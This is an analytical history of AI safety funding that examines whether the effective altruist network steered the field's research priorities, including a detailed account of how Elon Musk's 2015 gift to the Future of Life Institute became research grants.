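# Funding for AI safety from outside the effective altruist network

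## The effective altruist funding network and the claim that it set AI safety's priorities

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Read literally, that definition covers biased hiring software and autonomous weapons as well as systems that don't exist yet. Most people who call their own work "AI safety" have used the term more narrowly, to mean keeping very capable future systems under human control and aligning them, which means getting them to pursue the goals their makers intended. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the literal definition is simple and appealing but doesn't fit well with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. The definition matters to a history of the field's funding because, in the narrow sense, AI safety was so small before 2015 that a handful of donors could pay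 for all of it.

Many of the people in that small field, and much of its later money, came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers use evidence and calculation to decide where their money and working time will do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, according to Campos and Schiff's history of these donors, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Effective altruists usually compare causes by asking how large a problem is, whether money can help, and how little attention it already gets. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, trace how these criteria first led members to malaria nets and deworming pills. Some members later adopted longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of future generations. On that view, an event that could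 end human history outranks almost any present disease, and advanced AI became a leading candidate for such an event.

A common explanation of what AI safety researchers work on today is that a few well-connected people around this movement directed the money and so set the priorities. Seven organisations matter for judging it:

- GiveWell evaluates charities and recommends those that do the most good per dollar. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had both worked at a hedge fund, created it.
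- Open Philanthropy makes grants. It grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has long been the largest funder of AI safety and now calls itself Coefficient Giving.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism, in Oxford, promoted the movement under the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, studied threats to humanity's long-term future.
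- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked on mathematical theories of safe agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, studied risks that could lead to human extinction. Its members later developed the proposal that won a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust.
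- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston under the MIT professor Max Tegmark, began in 2014 and received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015.

The first five, together with the Berkeley rationalists (a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning), make up the effective altruist network. Jobs, board seats, grants and friendships connected them. CSER and FLI are harder to classify. FLI, for instance, took its largest early gift from Musk but relied on an FHI researcher to help run the resulting grants.

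### How small the field was

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) gives the best yearly count of early spending. He estimates that FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and a few researchers in industry joined the field. It reached about $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. MIRI was still the largest research group that year, with seven research fellows, but its budget of $1.75 million was little more than a quarter of the total.

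Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity or its prospects. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the relevant share of its budget. He counted money when researchers spent it, so he assumed that FLI's grantees, who won their awards in 2015, spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016 and 31% in 2017. For companies, he multiplied a rough guess at researchers' time by $300,000 per researcher. He left out near-term AI policy and any work on verification, auditing or transparency that computer scientists did for other reasons.

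Those exclusions are defensible, since nobody could easily have said which parts of mainstream computer science would turn out to matter. They do affect what the figures can prove. A university group working on ways to verify software would not appear in the count unless someone in the field thought of it as AI safety, and the post first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the concentration at FHI and MIRI therefore comes from asking people near those institutes what the field contained. Probably not all of it: GiveWell drew up its own list for GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) and found only five small institutes at work on the problem, three of them too new to have published budgets. (The fifth, beside FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI, was a Stanford project planned to last a hundred years.)

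The AI Impacts figures also group money by where the work was done rather than by who gave it. Farquhar counted the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge venture, under FHI, although Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for it through FLI. Treating his totals as a record of effective altruist giving therefore overstates that giving.

### Who paid before 2015

The earliest donors could not have been effective altruists, since the movement did not yet have a name. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the founding of MIRI in 2000, when Yudkowsky still planned to speed up the arrival of advanced AI; he turned to its dangers a few years later. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, funded the institute's Singularity Summit conferences from 2006, and Campos and Schiff call him MIRI's "lead donor". Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became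 the first investor in their company, DeepMind. At Oxford, FHI opened inside a new school for studying the century's large problems. James Martin, a wealthy author of books on computing, had endowed the school.

These donors cannot have given the two institutes much in any single year by later standards. GiveWell put FHI's budget at about $1 million for 2013 and MIRI's revenue at $1,237,557 for 2014.

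In 2011 GiveWell's Karnofsky explained that he would not recommend a grant to MIRI, even though he agreed with many of its most controversial views. His reasons, quoted by Taillandier and colleagues, were that he knew little about AI research himself and that few of the people who ought to know more endorsed MIRI's mission or its ability to carry it out. Open Philanthropy named AI a priority cause only in March 2015. So for most of the period in which FHI and MIRI were nearly the whole field, the network supplied the researchers and the ideas, and much of the money on record came from rich men outside it. If the network set priorities in those years, it did so mainly by deciding what to write about and persuading donors that it mattered.

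### The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed

By the summer of 2015 the network was also providing money. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1,186,000 to enlarge the grant programme that Musk was funding. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) ends with a list of its staff's relationships with other people involved in the process, which gives the most concrete picture of any document from the period of how close these people were.

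Daniel Dewey, an FHI research fellow, was heavily involved in running the programme and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts for the grant. He was also a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in the grant decision. Five applicants held or had held posts at FHI, where Beckstead had worked and was still a research associate. Two proposals came from MIRI. Its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had moved to GiveWell, and his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Two more proposals were made on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, and another was a long-standing donor to GiveWell. The list also includes more minor cases.

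The entries show that people knew each other, which was almost unavoidable in a field where two institutes had done nearly all the work. The cases for which the list gives numbers total at most eleven, out of more than 300 applications. Eleven would be a large share of the 37 funded projects, but the list does not distinguish funded applications from rejected ones. Open Philanthropy was satisfied that the review panel had judged proposals on quality, "without unduly prioritizing" either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. Its view is useful evidence because its people had read the proposals and attended the panel's final meeting, but they were also judging a process in which they had played an active part.

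The disclosure shows that although most of the money was Musk's, people from the network helped to administer the programme, commented on its progress, and applied to it. The donor's independence therefore does not establish who influenced the grants.

### The network explanation

No single work makes the whole case that the network determined what AI safety money paid for. The strongest version combines several works and begins with where the field's ideas came from. Campos and Schiff credit MIRI and FHI with most of the early influential articles on AI risk and with concepts that researchers still use, such as alignment and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). Only a minority of the two institutes' members had a background in technical AI research. So people who joined the field later inherited a description of the problem that a few dozen people,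 most from outside computer science, had worked out among themselves.

Open Philanthropy's AI programme began in earnest in 2016 and soon became the field's main grantmaker, with about $330 million in grants by 2023. The grants paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research, independent researchers and new organisations, and Campos and Schiff think Open Philanthropy could express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through all of them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from a group outside the field that campaigns on the present-day effects of algorithms, cites a similar figure, $336 million, as evidence that resources follow stories about distant superintelligence. The grants have continued. Transformer's critical article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports more than $205 million since January 2024 from Coefficient Giving, which also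 provides most of Transformer's own funding.

A funder that enters an established science can ask its scientists what is worth doing, but Karnofsky concluded in 2016 that no academic field had the relevant expertise on advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. Taillandier and colleagues take this as typical of the movement. They drew on some 60 interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and concluded that effective altruist organisations set out "to reshape the field as a whole", partly by challenging the authority of existing experts. If they are right, funders deciding whether to support work on the problem gave weight to the judgement of people who had a stake in one description of it.

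Grants also shaped who would apply for the next ones. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people in AI companies and safety organisations, and some promising newcomers, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding, and a quarter named a university group. The funder wanted to measure its own impact and presumably surveyed the people it could reach, so the true share across the field may well be lower, though a somewhat lower share would still be important. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe the same loop from outside the community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these sustain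 a single community whose moral convictions and knowledge claims reinforce each other. A student might read Bostrom's book in a campus group, take a job because of the community's career advice, and produce research that the next campus group reads.

All this is good evidence that the network was large, rich and cohesive. It is weaker evidence that the network set AI safety's priorities, since few of these works name a line of research that would have fared differently with other donors. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, does name one. Transformer reports that he called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a neural network compute) misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". His claim is specific enough to check against grant records, but on its own it is the opinion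 of one participant who would rather see other research.

Members of the network have also disagreed about what to fund. MIRI's researchers expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities and favoured mathematical theory. According to Campos and Schiff, influence passed from about 2015 to a group that expected gradual progress and preferred experiments on real systems. Its central figures were Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy already leaned that way in the 2015 proposals it said it favoured, which were on transparency, robustness when conditions change, well-calibrated uncertainty, and forecasting. Membership of the network therefore does not predict an agenda very well. Anyone defending the network explanation has to say whose agenda won inside it and why.

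### A wider version

The best-known critics of effective altruism's influence on AI, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, make a different and larger claim. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper, as summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its proponents use the language of safety to escape accountability. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper lists the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with these ideas, including Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and the investor Marc Andreessen,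 and puts their combined contribution at tens of billions of dollars.

If Gebru and Torres are right, Musk's gift came from outside the network but was not intellectually independent of it, because he shared the outlook that made superintelligence seem the thing to worry about. This is partly persuasive, since a donor can absorb a movement's ideas without knowing any of its members. But Gebru and Torres's category is too broad to explain safety grants. It includes both Moskovitz and Andreessen, who has campaigned against the worries that Moskovitz's money supports, so it cannot explain why one safety project received a grant and another did not. They mostly want to explain why companies are trying to build such systems at all, and a sum of tens of billions of dollars matches the scale of that effort.

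### Other explanations

Perhaps people funded this work because the arguments for it were good. Karnofsky knew the people at MIRI and shared many of their views, but in 2011 he still declined to recommend a grant, so something else had to change his mind. GiveWell's account describes a fairly serious search for reasons not to act. Its staff contacted senior computer scientists, read the published replies to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and found most of the objections unconvincing. They thought many critics attacked scenarios in which machines become conscious and resentful, when the worry was about a machine that competently pursues a badly specified goal.

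In January 2015 many leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, signed an FLI open letter that called for research on keeping AI beneficial. GiveWell could not tell whether they meant to endorse research on loss of control. It thought that if they did, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and that if they had signed without engaging with the question, that was worrying too, because the people best placed to examine the risk were not examining it. Since GiveWell drew the same conclusion on either reading, the letter was weak evidence for that conclusion. The fullest collection of objections and replies that GiveWell recommended was by Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI. Neither point makes the arguments wrong, but it is hard to separate persuasion from personal connection, because people often met the arguments through friends and colleagues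 who already believed them.

Another possibility is that the network dominated because hardly anyone else was funding the field. Effective altruists deliberately look for neglected causes, so they tend to be among the largest donors to any cause they choose, whether or not they push other funders aside. Transformer notes that the movement dominates AI safety but accounts for only a small part of the world's work on global health and animal welfare. It attributes this partly to the movement's early arrival in AI safety and partly to US federal agencies' limited interest in alignment research. Academics also had reason to stay away. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that anyone in his position who spent more time on AI safety would stop getting funding and have to support fewer students.

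The response to FLI's 2015 call for proposals is evidence against a variant of this explanation, which holds that few people outside the network wanted the money. GiveWell reported that FLI received more than 300 applications, requesting nearly $100 million in total, when Musk's gift allowed about $6 million for that round. Researchers were evidently willing to apply once somebody advertised funding. However, the call also covered projects on legal liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and the labour market, so the number of applications is weak evidence of how many people wanted to work on alignment in the narrow sense.

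Open Philanthropy's grants are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because all of them are consistent with one funder paying for most of the field and favouring research it finds convincing. Funding from donors with no ties to the network is a better test, provided that members of the network did not help choose the recipients.

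## How to tell whether a funding route was independent

A research grant has five stages: a donor decides to give, someone writes the call for proposals, someone administers the programme, people apply, and someone selects the recipients. Members of the effective altruist network can take part in any of these stages, even when the money comes from outside the network.

Suppose a shipping heiress who has never heard of effective altruism wants to spend $10 million on making AI safe. She asks a professor what that would involve. The professor, who used to work at FHI, says the neglected problem is losing control of very capable systems. She gives the money to a university, which asks the same professor to draft the call for proposals. The call invites work on "advanced future AI", so a group that studies bias in hiring software doesn't qualify. The programme manager advertises mainly on mailing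 lists that MIRI's readers follow, and cuts 200 short proposals to 60 before the reviewers see any of them. Two of the five reviewers have written papers with applicants. They leave the room when those applicants' proposals come up, but they help decide what counts as a good proposal in every other case.

Any one of these choices would tilt the grants towards the network's interests, even if nobody behaved badly. If the heiress avoided all of them by using an open call and a panel of strangers, most of the good proposals could still come from people who had learned about the subject at the network's workshops.

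Intermediaries can change a funder's plans even when the funder has stated them clearly. The economist Kyle Myers describes an example from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). Members of Congress regularly ask the NIH for research on particular topics, and after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17 they asked for work on that virus. NIH staff issued a call that included a Zika vaccine, but its subject was "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", and it also covered many resistant bacteria and emerging viruses. Staff told Myers that they use such calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. A small charity's advisers can presumably change a busy donor's plans in the same way.

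### What each explanation predicts

If the network set AI safety's priorities, grant topics should vary with its involvement. A funder with no network members at any stage should have funded noticeably different research than Open Philanthropy did, and a funder with a few should fall somewhere in between. If the priorities followed from good arguments, any funder that studied the problem carefully should have chosen similar topics. The topics should also be similar if the main constraint was a shortage of applicants, because every funder would have been choosing among proposals from the same few researchers.

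A list of grants therefore looks much the same whether the funder was persuaded by the arguments for AI safety or was limited by the proposals it received. The rejected proposals could help show which was true, but funders seldom publish them. If the funder was limited by the proposals it received, the funded projects should resemble the whole pool of applications, whereas a funder persuaded by the arguments would pick alignment projects out of a more varied pool.

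How similar two funders look also depends on how broadly their grants are categorized. Compared with a project on liability law, MIRI's mathematics and Paul Christiano's experiments both count as alignment research, even though they are competing approaches to it. A funder could therefore agree with the network that alignment matters and still disagree with most of its members about how to study it.

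### Two ways the comparison can mislead

Network members who take part in an outside route will tend to push its grants towards the kind Open Philanthropy was making. Suppose the heiress's programme funds mostly alignment research. Someone who doubts the network explanation could cite her as a stranger who reached the same conclusions independently, although the professor had reached them for her. Similar topics count against the network explanation only if few of its members were involved. Different topics despite heavy involvement would be stronger evidence against it, since they would suggest that the members had less power over that route than the explanation requires.

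A funder's own purpose can mislead in the opposite direction. A defence agency wants systems that work in combat, and a trust that supports broad scholarship will pay for historians and lawyers as well as computer scientists. Their grants would differ from Open Philanthropy's even if the network had never existed, so that difference isn't evidence of the network's power elsewhere. Checking what the same funder paid for before it took up AI can partly correct for this. If an agency had already spent 20 years funding software verification, its grants for verifying neural networks reveal little about effective altruists' influence.

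Both biases can affect the same grants, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The cleanest test would be to examine a funder that wanted to reduce the danger from very capable AI, as Open Philanthropy did, but had no contact with the network. Such funders may be rare, since before 2015 there was hardly anyone but FHI and MIRI to ask for advice.

### How far funders can change what scientists study

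The network explanation also depends on money having some influence over what researchers work on. Evidence from other fields suggests that funding does not easily change what established scientists study.

Myers measured this with the NIH's targeted calls, which set money aside for a specified topic. Scientists can instead propose their own topics in the NIH's ordinary competitions, so applying to a targeted call is a choice. Myers used text-matching software to score how closely each scientist's earlier papers resembled each call, giving more weight to rare shared terms. The data covered roughly 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, about one in 1,800 of which led to an application.

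Myers then modelled the decision to apply. It depended on the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work (s), the money on offer (p) and the number of competitors the scientist could expect, among other things. If V is the expected payoff from applying, the rate at which money makes up for a change of direction is

ε = (∂V/∂p) / (∂V/∂s)

which is the pull of extra money divided by the pull of extra similarity. Expected competition has to be in the model because a topic that many scientists like draws a crowd, and the crowd puts some of them off. Nobody can observe expectations directly, so Myers predicted each scientist's probability of applying and added up the probabilities for each call.

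Money had only a weak effect on how far scientists moved from their past work. Moving a scientist one standard deviation further away required a fourfold increase in funding. The estimate in the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), was an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is also a small step. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The step is roughly the difference between working next on a dengue vaccine and working next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Similarity mattered most at the top of the scale. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

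Changing topics is unusually expensive for medical researchers, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A mathematician or a machine learning researcher could probably switch for less. But studies that include other fields also find that funding has modest effects on what researchers study. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) used a sample of 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They statistically matched scientists whose funders had chosen the theme with similar scientists who had proposed their own. The scientists on thematic grants changed their research focus more, but both groups tended to return towards their earlier focus when the funding ended.

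Norwegian and Swiss data show even less movement. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger shifts in topic than ordinary ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the rest of the same researchers' output changed only gradually. Scientists seem to deliver what a funder asked for and otherwise continue their existing work. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European Union programmes with the NIH and found a similar gap. Funding policy clearly reshaped the projects but had a more moderate effect on the resulting publications. A list of grants is therefore good evidence of what a funder wanted, but weaker evidence of what the field ended up studying.

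*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), a Swedish study, complicates this. For a set of targeted calls, it compared funded applicants, rejected applicants and similar scientists who never applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as funded ones. Perhaps writing a proposal commits people to a subject, or perhaps the applicants were already heading that way. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have ruled out the second explanation. If the call did move them, whoever wrote it influenced far more people than the selection panel could fund.

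Researchers may be more likely to change topics when they lose funding than when they are offered more. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China. As relations between the two countries worsened, these scientists had more trouble getting funding and often changed topics. Those who changed lost less of their US funding than those who didn't. They may have had other reasons to drop a politically sensitive subject, so money probably doesn't explain all of the changes.

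Scientists also like new directions better when they choose them. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a survey in which 4,175 researchers considered a hypothetical grant of random size and length and picked the two most important changes it would allow them to make. A third included "pursue new directions", and no funder had named the direction.

On this evidence, a funder who wants more work on a topic should look for people who already do it. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) draws that conclusion for research policy, following the sociologist Jochen Gläser. In the early years of AI safety, a funder with no ties to the network who followed this advice would have found the same two institutes, and its grants would have resembled the network's even if nobody had steered them.

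Students differ from established researchers because they have no earlier programme to abandon. A working paper by Tania Babina and colleagues, summarised in NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?*, followed more than 235,000 people at 22 American universities. It used swings in federal support for narrow fields to separate the effect of funding from researchers' own choices. A larger federal share made graduate students and postdocs more likely to stay in academia or join a high-tech start-up, while more private money made them more likely to join established companies. These effects are on careers, not topics, but they suggest that a funder could shape a young field by deciding who enters it, even if it could persuade hardly any professors to change subject. The fellowships and student groups that Open Philanthropy paid for fit that pattern better than the idea that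 it converted established computer scientists.

### How much unrelated funders differ and overlap

Philanthropists and governments fund somewhat different science even where nobody suspects a network, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much a funder's purpose can affect what gets funded. In *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, Murray (2013) compared individual gifts of more than $10 million with federal funding at the 50 universities that spent the most on research. Medicine, engineering and energy, which Murray classed as "translational" fields, received 73% of the gifts and 56% of the federal money.

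Studies of single topics support this. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) found that government agencies supported every kind of research on the gene-editing technique, while philanthropies concentrated on developing the technology. In *Funding sources and breast cancer research frame*, government-funded papers focused more on molecular biology, and privately funded ones on treatment and diagnosis. Yet the wealthy philanthropists interviewed for *Rationalizing Science* said they favoured basic research and cared little about commercial uses. They weren't the donors in the other studies, so this doesn't prove that funders say one thing and support another, but it is a reason to judge them by their grants.

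Murray also distinguished donors who fill gaps from donors who add to what is already well funded. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, helped pay for a telescope to search for alien civilisations, a project that had always struggled to get steady government support. David Koch gave $100 million for cancer research at MIT, where federal money was plentiful. Effective altruists look for gaps, so a government agency that adds to established computer science could fund different topics from them for that reason alone.

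Unrelated funders also often support the same recipients. For *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2024) extracted nearly a million grants from American tax records. They found that 35% of grants stayed in the donor's home state, compared with about 5% if giving were random, and that 69% of funding relationships continued the next year, compared with 8% in a randomised network. In the preprint, Shekhtman and colleagues (2022) calculated that two funders with one recipient in common were 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random. In 2019, for example, 113 foundations gave to both Harvard and MIT.

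Some of this overlap reflects geography, and a university is a much broader recipient than a small AI safety institute. Even so, support for the same organisations is not enough to show that two AI safety funders coordinated. Shekhtman and colleagues also suggest that professional and social ties help explain why donors give locally. Friendships between funders and grantees are probably common in philanthropy, so a few in AI safety don't show that its grants were unusual.

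### Questions for every route

- Whose money was it, and who persuaded the donor that AI was worth funding?
- Who wrote the call, and which kinds of research did it exclude?
- Who ran the programme, advertised it and screened proposals before the reviewers saw them?
- Who chose the recipients, and had they worked with or for any of the applicants?
- Who applied, and how many of them already worked on AI safety?
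- What was the funder trying to achieve, and what had it paid for before?
- Which research questions did the grants pay for, and was Open Philanthropy paying for the same ones?

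## How Elon Musk's 2015 donation became research grants

Elon Musk's gift to FLI paid for the first open competition in AI safety research, and the people who ran it documented it in unusual detail. Members of the effective altruist network took part at every stage between Musk's decision and the grants, though their influence varied widely.

### The founding of FLI

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes starting FLI in the first weeks of 2014, while on tour for a popular physics book. He and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studied psychology, wanted a nonprofit that would help people manage powerful technologies. They chose "Future of Life" partly because Bostrom's institute was already using "Future of Humanity". They first recruited Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who had run physics grant competitions with Tegmark for a decade. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, agreed after an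 hour-long call to donate up to $100,000 a year. The fifth founder was Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard.

Tallinn, one of the new institute's five founders, was its clearest link to the network. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) list him as a co-founder of CSER and a donor to FHI and MIRI, the network's two research institutes. In *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), CSER welcomed FLI as an ally in its cause, although FLI soon came to prefer the gentler phrase "beneficial AI".

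### How Musk came to give

On 2 August 2014, before FLI approached him, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". Tegmark contacted him, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend a conference, and possibly fund a research programme that FLI would announce there.

According to Tegmark, Musk almost backed out on 27 December. He feared that a safety programme would give people a false sense of security, letting reckless researchers press ahead while pretending to care about safety. Tegmark replied that the programme would make the subject mainstream and draw more AI researchers into it. After their call dropped, Musk emailed to offer $5 million over three years, and in the same message suggested making it $10 million.

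The public explanation was different, and the dates don't support it. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted Musk as saying that leading AI researchers had called safety important and that he agreed with them. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the grants that summer, attributed the gift to the wide agreement shown by FLI's open letter. But Musk's email came a week before the conference and two weeks before the letter became public, so he offered the money before most of these researchers had said anything in public. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) also lists Musk among the first signatories. The prospect of winning over AI researchers may well have persuaded him, since that was Tegmark's argument on the phone.

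Bostrom's book is therefore the best-documented influence on Musk, and Fortune (2020) reported that Bostrom's views had influenced him. Tallinn's role is less clear. He paid for the conference and spoke in the same session as Musk, but Tegmark recalls approaching Musk himself and doesn't mention an introduction. Musk was also connected to Cambridge through CSER, which called him one of its advisers when it welcomed the gift (CSER, 2015).

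These events do not settle whether the network set the field's priorities. Musk's money was not independent of the network's ideas, because he had taken up the concern raised in its most widely read book. But one would also expect the book to convince some readers if its arguments were good. Musk also had his own doubts about safety research, which FLI had to answer before he would donate.

### The conference and the research agenda

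The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference "The Future of AI" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), reports 79 participants and lists Tallinn as the sole funder. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the three founders of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. No committee member worked for FHI, MIRI or Open Philanthropy.

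The network had a larger presence among the participants. At least five FHI staff and at least four MIRI staff attended, as did Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy. These ten people made up about an eighth of the conference. Economists and lawyers had their own sessions, and one afternoon was devoted to the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke that afternoon, and Yudkowsky was on the panel.

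Musk announced his gift at the end of that session. He didn't say how much he was giving, because SpaceX was two days away from a rocket launch and its staff didn't want competing headlines. FLI published the figure on 15 January.

The conference's most important product for the grants was a document listing research priorities. Tegmark says that FLI prepared it beforehand with help from Russell and a group of volunteers, including Daniel Dewey, János Krámar and Richard Mallah. Dewey worked at FHI, and Krámar had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in 2010. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) describes Dewey as one of the document's principal authors. The conference participants then revised the document, and FLI called it the basis for the grant programme in its annual report.

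So a member of the network helped to define the subject before FLI invited applications. Others shaped it too. Russell had a far higher standing among computer scientists than anyone at FHI, and dozens of researchers from universities and companies had a chance to object to the draft. They might have objected more to a narrow programme on superintelligence, but the document also covered law, economics and the verification of ordinary software.

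### The rules of the competition

FLI opened applications about a week after it announced the size of the gift. Tegmark says it could move that quickly only because he and Aguirre had run similar competitions for physicists. Their procedures came from ordinary science funding, and FLI promised applicants confidential peer review like that of the major US agencies.

The money went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Such a fund is an account at a charity that makes grants on an adviser's recommendation. FLI collected the applications, organised the reviews and chose the recipients, whom it recommended to the fund. The fund was legally the grantmaker and dealt with the universities' grants offices, while FLI kept in touch with the researchers.

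The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million in two categories. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support small teams for up to three years. Centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million would establish research centres on AI policy, including forecasting. FLI expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but reserved the right to change these shares after seeing the applications. It capped overhead, the charge that universities add for buildings and administration, at 15%.

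Any project was eligible if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Example topics included proofs that software meets its specification, liability for autonomous systems, a ban on some weapons, privacy under surveillance, and labour market forecasts. FLI gave priority to work that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". A project on present-day systems could also get priority if its results were likely to be a first step towards that goal.

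The call's broad scope and its priority for AI far beyond current systems probably came from different people. Economists and lawyers at the conference had worked on jobs, liability and weapons without much help from FHI or MIRI. The priority matches what those two institutes had been writing about for years. A group that studied privacy could apply, but had to compete with proposals that fitted the priority better.

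FLI also wanted to pay for research that would otherwise go undone. In its call for proposals, it warned that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a company's laboratory. It also promised to rate proposals by their expected positive impact per dollar. Both ideas resemble how effective altruists choose causes, but they are weak evidence of influence. Many private donors look for gaps that governments leave, and a funder with $6 million has good reason to care about costs.

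### Three hundred applications

Applicants for project grants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. FLI didn't require earlier publications on the subject, because it hoped to bring in people from other areas. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI's annual report later gave the sum as $105 million. FLI invited about 75 applicants, roughly the strongest quarter, to submit full proposals.

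Applicants with questions about project grants wrote to Dewey. FLI asked people to forward the call to colleagues and mailing lists. Someone shared it on LessWrong, the rationalists' online forum, in a post titled *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, hoping that members would apply.

The replies show one applicant deciding what to propose. One reader had at least three ideas and couldn't choose between them. Another advised him to pick the one that best fitted the call's criteria, and guessed that a general inquiry into the nature of human values would do badly, because FLI seemed to prefer work closer to code. The first reader submitted a proposal on how AI systems could learn concepts as people do, reached the second round and eventually won $20,000. He had already written a paper on the subject, so the call didn't get him interested in it, but it probably affected which of his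 ideas he wrote up. It is unclear from this one case how often the call had that effect on applicants.

Open Philanthropy influenced the first round while it was still deciding whether to give any money. Lempel read the applications with the help of Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei also joined FLI's review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and ten did. In a review written a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy said its impression was that those ten would have failed without his support. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected by the panel or withdrawn.

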